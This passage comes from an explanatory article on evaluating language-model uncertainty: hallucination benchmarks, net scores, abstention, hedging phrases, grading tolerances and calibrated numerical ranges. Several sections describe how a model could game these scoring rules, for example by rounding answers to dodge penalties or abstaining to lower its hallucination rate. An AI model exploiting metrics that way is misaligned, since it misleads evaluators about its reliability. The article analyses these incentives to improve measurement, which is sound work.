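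By that test, the models did poorly at high stakes. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The evidence on prompts bears on whether models really follow a stated threshold or just react to the wording. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary, unstated scoring has an advantage, because real users rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers.

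### The AA-Omniscience net score and hallucination rate

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test that applies the threshold rule with a penalty of 1. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Each question had a short exact answer, such as a date, name or number. The models had no search tools. They were told in the prompt that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong.

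A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions,

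$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

A partially correct answer leaves the net score unchanged, just as an abstention does. A model unsure of the decimal place could therefore write "25" without risking a penalty, so the rule rewards it for rounding a number instead of stating its uncertainty.

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It resembles 1 minus the error capture rate, except that it counts every abstention as a question the model couldn't have answered, even if a forced guess would have been right. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly, and a model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0%.

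Net scores have risen a great deal since 2025. That year, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 and only three scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with a net score of 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. The model also has the highest accuracy, 79%.

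If 79 of 100 answers are right and the net score is 67, about 12 are wrong and the other 9 are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or about 57% (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%). The leading model's rate is this high because it is a share of only the 21 questions the model didn't get fully right. A model with 40 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 48 abstentions would give just as many wrong answers per 100 questions but have a hallucination rate of 20%.

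Now imagine a cautious model that gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong and abstains on the other 48. Its hallucination rate is 4% and its net score is 48. Whether it is better than Fable 5.2 depends on the penalty $L$:

$$79 - 12L \;<\; 50 - 2L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L > 2.9.$$

| Penalty | Threshold t | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 48 |
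| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly better for someone who minds a wrong number as much as they value a right one, but clearly worse for someone who would rather have nine blanks than one error. The comparison keeps both models' replies fixed, though Fable 5.2 might abstain more and lose fewer points if the prompt included a 9-point penalty for each error.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, resembles the cautious model in having a low hallucination rate, 4%, which is the lowest Artificial Analysis lists. But that rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because models with very different accuracies can have the same rate. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64, which limits its accuracy to about 66%. If its accuracy were 65%, it would overtake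 Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 1.3. At 50% it would match the cautious model and need a penalty of 2.9, and at 20% it would need 6.7. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third on the same list with a rate of 8%. A model that small presumably achieves this by abstaining on most of the questions.

### Risk-coverage curves and the F-score

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the full range of trade-offs between errors and blanks for a model, whereas a penalty fixes one. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a researcher ranks the answers by some measure of confidence, calculates the risk for the most confident few, and recalculates it as less confident answers are added, until coverage reaches 100%. Risk rises with coverage if the confidence measure helps separate right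 answers from wrong ones; otherwise the curve is flat.

Moon's results supply a few points on such a curve. They rank forced guesses on 500 questions by the models' own ratings of those guesses, which Moon corrected with the help of questions whose answers were known. Averaged over the 12 model versions, the points are roughly these (the last column follows from the others):

| Coverage | Right among answered | Risk | Right among the newly added answers |
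|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 89% | 11% | |
| 17% | 82% | 18% | 80% |
| 46% | 71% | 29% | 65% |
| 100% | 47% | 53% | 27% |

On the penalty scale, the score per question at any point is

$$\text{coverage} \times \frac{\text{accuracy among answered} - t}{1-t},$$

so it is positive only if the answers are right more often than $t$. But the best place to stop depends on the newly added answers. At $t = 0.5$, going from 17% to 46% coverage pays, since 65% of the extra answers are right, even though the risk rises from 18% to 29%. Going on to 100% doesn't pay. At $t = 0.75$ the model should stop at around 17%.

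A model's own abstentions give only one point on a risk-coverage curve, so comparing two models' risk is fair only when their coverage is similar. With the plain prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of SimpleQA with a risk of 57%, while o4-mini answered 97% with a risk of 79%. We can't tell from this which model's answers are more reliable, because GPT-5-mini may have answered only the easier questions. When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98% with a risk of 78%, practically the same as o4-mini.

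The people who built SimpleQA also wanted a single number and offered an *F-score*. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right,

$$F = \frac{2}{\dfrac{N}{c} + \dfrac{A}{c}} = \frac{2c}{N+A}.$$

With the plain prompt, GPT-5-mini scores 0.23 on this measure and o4-mini scores 0.21, even though o4-mini is more accurate. Always abstaining earns 0, the worst possible score, whereas it can be the best choice under a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers.

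The F-score contains a threshold of its own, and an odd one. One more attempt adds 1 to $A$ and, with probability $p$, adds 1 to $c$. That raises the score on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{N+A} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

So a guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. For GPT-5-mini, that threshold is about 12%. The table of its results is consistent with this. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of 9%, and its F-score fell slightly, to 0.22. The threshold can never exceed 50% and is lowest for the weakest models, and both properties are undesirable for someone looking up drug doses.

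### Sets that mix in questions without an answer

Everything so far assumes that the questions can be answered. Many tests of abstention also include unanswerable questions, where abstaining is the right response, and a test might give it the same credit as a correct answer to an answerable question.

Suppose a test has 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. Model C never abstains. Model D sometimes does:

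| | Right (of 90) | Wrong (of 90) | Abstained (of 90) | Abstained (of 10) | Handled correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 81 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 62 |
| Model D | 72 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 62 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

C and D handle the same number of questions correctly. They also tie on the net score, because C answers more of the answerable questions correctly but invents numbers for all ten unanswerable ones, while D invents only one. Scoring the two kinds of question separately shows the difference. C scores 90% on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones, while D scores 80% and 90%.

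The pooled result also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is an arbitrary choice by whoever assembled the test. With 10 answerable and 90 unanswerable questions and the same behaviour in each group, C would handle 9 correctly, D 89, and the model that always abstains 90, so always abstaining would rank best instead of worst.

The mix changes the incentive as well. Say that abstaining earns a full point on an unanswerable question and nothing on an answerable one, and that a model puts the chance that a question is unanswerable at $u$. Answering now pays only when

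$$p > t + u(1-t).$$

With no penalty for errors, this reduces to $p > u$. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore reward abstention, because the proof by Kalai and colleagues applies only when an abstention earns 0 on every question. But a model that can't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions will then abstain more or less often depending on its estimate of how many are unanswerable, so its abstention rate is little evidence of whether its markers track its errors.

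*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about a database and scores their queries and explanations separately. The model must write a query if the question is answerable, ask for clarification if it is ambiguous, or explain what is missing if it has no answer. In a preliminary step, models also classify each question as one of these three types. Pooled accuracy on this step is misleading because 53.8% of the questions are ambiguous, so a model that always replied "ambiguous" would score 53.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model tested, scored about the same, with 51.6% on one half of the test and 56.1% on the other.

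A single overall percentage would have hidden that the models' weakness lay almost entirely in ambiguous questions. On average, models identified 98 to 99% of answerable questions and 85 to 89% of those without an answer. Four large open models recognised only 58 to 59% of the ambiguous questions, and five smaller ones recognised 36 to 42%.

Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately doesn't remove every shortcut. A program that answered every question with "the data do not contain this" would have a perfect abstention rate on the unanswerable group. Its low score on the answerable group would reveal the problem if the test reports both scores. Sullutrone and colleagues also require an explanation for each abstention, which must be accepted by a majority of three language models that are told what is missing. The models accepted some explanations that human annotators rejected,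 so the scores on unanswerable questions may be slightly too high.

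## How well markers follow errors in released models

Language models hedge wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, even when nobody asks them to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and recorded which replies contained words of doubt. The prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty, so an ordinary user might see similar hedges. The questions covered trivia, geography, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and few of them are likely to have been about quantities.

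The models answered each question in a complete version and in a version with a key name removed. The published percentages imply these counts for the two versions together:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (an error capture rate of 0.25) and 11.1% of their right ones (a correct-answer retention of 0.89), which gives a J of 0.14. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. So a hedge is a reason to check an answer, but someone who checked only the hedged answers would find 128 errors and miss 390.

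Sadi and colleagues summarise the same weakness with an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 0.5. For a marker that is either present or absent, AUROC equals $(1+J)/2$, or 0.57 here. The published figure differs slightly because it uses three levels of wording instead of two.

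The capture rate, the share of wrong answers that a model hedged, varied a lot between models. It was 39% for Gemma 4 31B and only 18% for Nemotron 3 Super. Without knowing how often each model hedged right answers, we can't tell whether Gemma's hedges tracked its errors more closely or Gemma just hedged more often overall.

The coding also used a fairly strict definition of a hedge. "I think" and "might" counted as hedges, but "likely" was coded as a plain statement, so "It was likely 2,660" would have counted as unhedged. A broader definition would raise capture and lower retention, so J could rise or fall.

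The models almost never declined outright to answer a complete question. They declined 12 of 710 times, and nine of those were on exam questions that referred to answer options the researchers hadn't shown them. Of the answers they did give, 39% were wrong.

The models asked for clarification or declined more often when a name was removed from a question, as when a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did so 34% of the time and otherwise guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. They hedged 27% of these wrong guesses, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Among unhedged answers, the share of errors rose from about 35% for complete questions to 49% for questions missing a name. Only 27 of the 471 guesses named the person the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

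Two raters agreed closely on which replies were right or wrong, but both had labelled requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues found this before the final analysis and moved 247 replies to the abstention group. Otherwise, many of these requests would have looked like hedged errors and made the models' hedging seem more informative than it was.

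### What a particular phrase is worth

Counting all hedges together may hide useful differences between them. If answers marked "probably" were right 80% of the time and answers marked "possibly" were right 30% of the time, a reader could learn a lot from the choice of word. The words wouldn't need their ordinary meanings, as long as the model used them consistently.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with what they call *marker confidence*, the share of right answers among those that carry a given phrase. For phrase $W$, dataset $D$ and model $M$,

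$$\text{Conf}(W,D,M) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}.$$

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 80%. Marker confidence measures how often answers with the marker are right, not what the words mean to people or how sure the model is internally.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted each model to answer "yes", "no" or with the letter of an option, and to add exactly one phrase showing its confidence. They grouped replies without a phrase separately. They calculated how often answers with each phrase were correct on one part of a dataset, then used that rate to predict accuracy on new questions from the same dataset or a different one. For comparison,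 they also asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Prediction | Average gap between predicted and actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phrase's record on the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| Phrase's record on another dataset | 17.7 points |
| The model's stated confidence score | 16.6 points |

The phrases seem to do better than the scores as long as the subject doesn't change, and they did for every model except GPT-4o. But this comparison favors the phrases, because their predicted accuracy is based on thousands of graded answers from the same dataset, while the scores come straight from the model. A model that added "probably" to every answer would have a gap close to zero, because the phrase's predicted accuracy would equal the model's overall accuracy on that dataset. Like a constant confidence score of 60%, the phrase would be well calibrated but useless for picking out errors.

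The larger gap across datasets is also weaker evidence against the markers than it looks, because harder questions raise the error rate of marked answers even if capture and retention stay fixed. Marker confidence rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. This means "probably" doesn't correspond to a fixed figure such as 70% across datasets, but it doesn't prove that the models use the word erratically.

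The order of the phrases is better evidence. If each phrase keeps the same relation to error, a harder dataset should lower the accuracy of both "almost certain" and "possibly" but leave "almost certain" higher. Liu and colleagues ranked the phrases by marker confidence on each dataset and compared the rankings. The average correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. Rare phrases make the rankings noisy, since the measured accuracy of a phrase that appears ten times has a margin of error of about 23 points. But keeping only phrases that appeared at least 100 times left the average at 0.21, so this noise is probably not the main explanation.

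Liu and colleagues also criticise the models because only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset had a phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. That seems too harsh for yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about such a question will still be right about half the time, so even an honest "I'm just guessing" should have a marker confidence near 50%. When the question is an open one about a number, an ignorant guess is nearly always wrong, so an honest "I'm just guessing" should have a marker confidence near zero.

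### What a phrase reveals about internal confidence

Track records mix up how a model uses a phrase with how much it knows. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, removed correctness from the measure. Their *marker internal confidence* (MIC) is the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a phrase. If $S$ sentences contain phrase $E$,

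$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ containing } E} \text{conf}(s), \qquad \text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k(s).$$

A sentence's confidence is measured by repeating the question 20 times, as in the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues. A second model compares each new reply with the sentence, and $x_k$ is 0 if they are consistent, 1 if they aren't and 0.5 if the judgment is unclear. The confidence is 1 minus the average $x_k$. For example, if a model writes "It was likely 2,660", and 14 of the 20 replies agree, 4 give another number and 2 don't address the question, the sentence's confidence is $1 - (4+1)/20 = 0.75$. The MIC of "likely" is the average confidence of all sentences containing "likely".

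The researchers did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. The answers were a mix of names, places, yes or no, exam options and some quantities. One dataset, PopQA, contained only questions about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors, birthplaces and occupations.

As with track records, a phrase's MIC predicted the confidence of a new sentence better when both came from the same dataset. The average error across the models was 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 between datasets, and all 13 models had a larger error between datasets.

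The problem is easy to see in the values for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. PopQA and SimpleQA contain questions about obscure facts, SciQ contains science exam questions, and in HaluEval the model judges whether a given response contains a hallucination.

| Phrase | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
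| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Confidence is much higher for "possibly" in a science answer than for "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact. Within SimpleQA, average confidence for all four phrases lies between 0.50 and 0.61, and it is higher for "might" than for "probably". The confidence of individual sentences typically differs from their phrase's average by about 0.15, which is more than the gap between "possibly" and "probably" on SimpleQA.

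This narrow band is typical. Liu and Cohan measure it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Across the phrases a model used on one dataset, the coefficient ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's phrases averaged 0.80, a coefficient of 0.08 would mean that they typically differed from this average by only about 0.06. For 12 of the 13 models, the coefficient was higher when calculated for a single phrase across datasets. For most models, then, the confidence behind a phrase varied more when the subject changed than when the phrase did.

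One possible explanation is that a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has little uncertainty to express. Liu and Cohan reject this because confidence generally spanned the full range from 0 to 1 on each task. That check is fairly weak, since a few low-confidence sentences are enough to stretch the range even if the model repeats almost everything else 20 times out of 20. Some of the crowding may therefore come from high confidence, particularly in the stronger models.

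At first sight the order of the phrases looks much more stable here than in the 2025 results. The average correlation between rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, and when they removed the unhedged sentences most of the stability disappeared:

| Model | Ranking correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
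|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for 11 models and rose for two, including Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these models are fairly consistent in whether they hedge, but which hedge they choose depends heavily on the subject. A reader is probably better off treating "probably", "likely" and "possibly" as one signal than trying to rank them.

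A marker can differ more from the model's internal confidence in a single sentence than it does on average. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet its internal confidence in this sentence was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.35 for "uncertain" on the same dataset.

Liu and Cohan's results describe words such as "likely" and "might", not statements that the model lacks a source, such as "cannot verify". To collect phrases, they told a language model to ignore any that mentioned information, records or a knowledge base, and gave "not available in my current knowledge base" as an example of what to leave out. That makes sense if the aim is to compare phrases that fit any sentence.

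### The few results on numerical answers

None of these experiments singles out numbers that a model has to recall. Liu and colleagues included GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with numerical answers, but turned it into a yes-or-no test. One item describes a man who writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, then asks whether he writes 223 pages a year (the correct answer is 624). The model only had to judge the number it was given. Rejecting 223 may be much easier than finding 624, so the low average error on this dataset, 6.7 points, is little evidence about how models mark their own figures.

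Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 on GSM8K with numerical answers. They gave the models a list of uncertainty phrases and worked examples, and had them reason through each problem. To turn the phrases into probabilities, they compiled human judgements of 115 phrases from earlier psychology research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Toss-up", for instance, has a value of 0.50. They then checked whether wrong answers had more doubtful wording than right ones.

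Wrong answers tended to have more doubtful wording than right answers in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the AUROC was below 0.5, so right answers tended to have the more doubtful wording. A reader who trusted the confident-sounding numbers and checked the doubtful ones would have done slightly worse there than one who picked numbers to check at random.

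This is a weak warning because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, presumably gets most of these problems right, which leaves few errors to measure. Errors in word problems also tend to be slips in reading or calculation, whereas a wrong headcount is more likely to come from a missing or confused memory. A model might be better or worse at detecting memory errors than slips.

Duan and colleagues blame the human scale, since a phrase may not mean the same thing to a model as to a person. Their remedy, VOCAL, estimates each phrase's value from how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, and pulls similar phrases towards similar values. With these values, the phrases predicted errors about as well as methods that sample many answers. VOCAL is in effect a smoothed version of marker confidence, so it may have the same weakness when the subject changes. It also requires a large collection of graded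 answers, which a person reading a single figure in a chatbot's reply doesn't have.

### Abstention in newer models

These experiments don't include the newest commercial models, but their developers publish some figures on abstention in *system cards*, the reports on testing and risk that accompany a release. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards; see Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.) Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Claude Opus 5 had earlier also given more right answers, more wrong ones and fewer abstentions than Opus 4.8. The questions cover facts of all kinds, not only numbers.

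Anthropic's net score in an earlier card was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. If the 5.1 card uses the same rule, the lower net score means Mythos 5.1 gained slightly more wrong answers than right ones, though a difference this small could be chance.

It doesn't follow that the model became worse at choosing when to abstain. Suppose a model's knowledge stays the same and it starts to give some answers that it used to withhold. J rises if those answers are right more often than the model would be if it always answered, and falls if they are right less often. Extra answers that are right 45% of the time therefore lower J for a model that would get 60% right if it always answered, but raise J for one that would get 40% right. The net score falls in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, readers would need the developer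 to publish forced guesses for the questions on which the model abstained.

A more accurate model may not have better markers. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Mythos 5, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, the factual test that penalizes errors, but ranked 15th on how rarely it answered wrongly when it didn't have the right answer. The newer Fable 5.2 also combines high accuracy with a high hallucination rate.

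Part of this is arithmetic. Take the model from the worked example, which would get 60 of 100 figures right and marks 24 of its 40 wrong ones, along with 6 right ones. Now let it learn 20 of the figures it had wrong and give them without a marker. What happens to its markers depends on which 20 it learns:

| What the model learns | Marked errors | Unmarked errors | Capture | J | Wrong among unmarked |
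|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 20 figures it used to mark | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 18% |
| 12 it used to mark, 8 it didn't | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 10% |
| 4 it used to mark, 16 it didn't | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0% |

In the second row, the model has learned only figures that it previously got wrong and marked. It gives the same 16 wrong figures as before, and a reader is better off because an unmarked figure is now more likely to be right. Yet J falls from 0.50 to 0.13, and if markers are counted as abstentions, the hallucination rate rises from 35% to 62%.

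That row may be closer to reality than the last one. More training data may supply figures the model lacked. It may do less to correct an outdated headcount that thousands of web pages repeat, which the model would give without a marker. If so, the errors that remain as models improve will tend to be those that never had a marker. Neither the system cards nor the AA-Omniscience rankings test this explanation, and a developer's choice of how readily a model should answer could produce the same pattern.

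The experiments on phrases don't suggest that ability alone solves the problem either. Across Liu and Cohan's 13 models, the more accurate ones used each phrase more consistently from one dataset to the next, but the levels of confidence their different phrases expressed were also more alike. Liu and colleagues also found that in more accurate models, the accuracy of answers with a given phrase varied less across datasets, though this may be partly because those models do well on every dataset.

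A more capable model doesn't always answer more questions and get more of them wrong. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 could have improved by knowing more, by abstaining on the right questions, or by abstaining on more questions of every kind. Finding out which would again require forced guesses.

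## Uncertainty about the size of a number

A name is usually either right or wrong, but a number can be nearly right. If a model answers that CERN had 2,655 staff at the end of 2019, and the true figure is 2,660, the grader's tolerance determines whether the answer counts as correct and whether a marker of uncertainty was warranted. If the model adds "but I'm not sure", the marker flags a real error when the grader requires the exact figure, but it is a false alarm when the grader allows 1% either way.

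### How graders set the tolerance range

The original SimpleQA required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised set of 1,000 questions, replaced that rule with a stated range for each numerical answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served around the world in 2019 is 8,282. A model answered 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule but is now correct because it falls within the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

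The width of the range depends on the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Tolerance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | none | 89 |
| Medium quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | about ±1% | 84 |
| Larger quantities | about ±5% | 12 |

Another 16 answers were codes, identifiers or errors rather than quantities. CERN's 2,660 would fall in the middle size class, with an accepted range of about 2,633 to 2,687. An answer of "2,655" would pass, but "2,700" would fail even if the model had rounded on purpose. Because the tolerance jumps at 10,000, a hedged answer that is 3% off counts as a caught error for an organisation with 9,900 staff but as a false alarm for one with 10,100.

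Haas and colleagues report that the new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Gemini answered nearly everything, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and the gain is about 20 more correct answers, or one in ten of the number questions. A looser rule can also change how systems compare. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless networks, GPT-4o scored 68.0% with tolerance ranges and 51.8% when answers had to be within 0.1%. A system that checked its answers with tools lost 5.6 points under the stricter rule, because most of its answers were exact.

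A tolerance range can be too wide as well as too narrow. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, sets tolerances of 0.2% to 5%, based on how much small rounding differences in the inputs change the answer. Some mistakes change the answer by less than the tolerance. In one kind of radiation calibration, grading the final answer never detected when a solver left out either of two required correction factors.

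Approximate wording causes a different problem, because anyone who reuses these grades to study markers would lose some wrong numbers from the table. The grading instructions from Haas and colleagues include an example where the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. The answer "100k", an error of 17%, is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. "I think it's 100k" would still be incorrect, since a hedged answer that commits to a wrong number counts as wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the same treatment of hedged errors in the original test.

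### From spread to the chance of being right

Suppose a model's belief about the true value is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on its answer, with standard deviation $s$, and that its errors really do follow this distribution. The answer counts as right if the error is at most $d$ in either direction. Dividing the error by $s$ gives a standard normal variable $Z$, so

$$P(\text{right}) = P\!\left(-\frac{d}{s} \le Z \le \frac{d}{s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) - 1,$$

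where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $z$. The last step uses the symmetry of the curve. With both $s$ and $d$ as percentages of the value, the chance of being right is:

| Spread s | Tolerance ±1% | Tolerance ±5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 68% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 38% | 99% |
| 5% | 16% | 68% |
| 10% | 8% | 38% |

Under the threshold rule, a model should give a number only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$, which requires

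$$\frac{d}{s} > \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

At $t = 0.75$ the right-hand side is 1.15. A model should then leave CERN's headcount unmarked only if its spread is at most about 23 people with a tolerance of ±1%, or about 116 people with ±5%. A model with a spread of 2%, or 53 people, should mark the figure at ±1% but not at ±5%, although its spread is the same in both cases.

People who ask chatbots for numbers rarely say how close the answer has to be. A range lets readers apply their own tolerance, so the model doesn't have to assume one. If "between 2,500 and 2,800" is a 95% range, the standard deviation is about 77, because a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. The midpoint then has about a 27% chance of being within 1% of the truth and a 92% chance of being within 5%.

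The formula gives the wrong probability if the belief is centred on the wrong number. A model that learned CERN's 2015 headcount of 2,531 and applied it to 2019 would give an answer nearly 5% too low. With a spread of 1% and a tolerance of 1%, the formula would give that answer a 68% chance of being right, when the real chance is practically zero.

Beliefs about remembered numbers may not be bell-shaped. A model might be 70% sure that a number is 2,660 and otherwise suspect 3,430, the total that includes fellows. That belief has a standard deviation of about 350, so the bell-curve formula gives 2,660 a 6% chance of being within 1% of the true number. The actual chance is 70%, because the model is almost certain of both figures and unsure only which one is meant. The spread is also a poor guide for small counts that must match exactly, where accuracy depends on the probability of one particular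 whole number.

### Whether stated ranges hold the true value

*Interval coverage* is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. (It is unrelated to coverage, the share of questions a model answers.) A model's 95% ranges should have an interval coverage of 95%, but it could reach 100% by always answering "between zero and a trillion". Researchers therefore often use the *interval score*, which penalises both width and misses. For a range from $L$ to $U$ at confidence level $1-\alpha$,

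$$\text{interval score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance of the true value outside the range},$$

and lower is better. For CERN's 2,660, a 95% range of 2,500 to 2,800 scores 300. The narrower range of 2,500 to 2,600 scores $100 + 40 \times 60 = 2{,}500$.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models gave their ranges in powers of ten too. Three small commercial models had far too low an interval coverage, and asking for more certainty barely helped. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 500 test questions:

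| Requested level | Ranges that held the true value |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that each time a model answers, it uses only a random part of the distribution it could infer from the information it has, and treats that part as the whole. If the part contains a share $\beta$ of the probability, a range at level $1-\alpha$ has a true coverage of $(1-\alpha)\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$ this gives 59%, 62% and 64%, close to the observed figures. But a model that gave the same range whatever level was requested would also produce a plateau, so the fit is only weak support for their explanation.

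Their next result suggests that GPT-4o-mini's written ranges leave out some of its uncertainty. When they built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different powers of ten, interval coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. But the interval score got worse at the 90% level, so some of these ranges were wider than necessary.

Larger and newer models are overconfident too. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious or of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The researchers computed the reference answers from survey and other data, choosing statistics that don't appear in that form in published sources. The models' 95% ranges contained the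 true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. More reasoning effort made the ranges slightly wider but didn't reliably improve coverage.

Some of the reference figures come from samples of only a few hundred people, so sampling noise probably caused some of the misses. It can't have caused most of them, because the typical error was above 20% of the true value for nearly every model. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that six frontier models' stated beliefs about such quantities were only about as informative as five samples from the underlying data.

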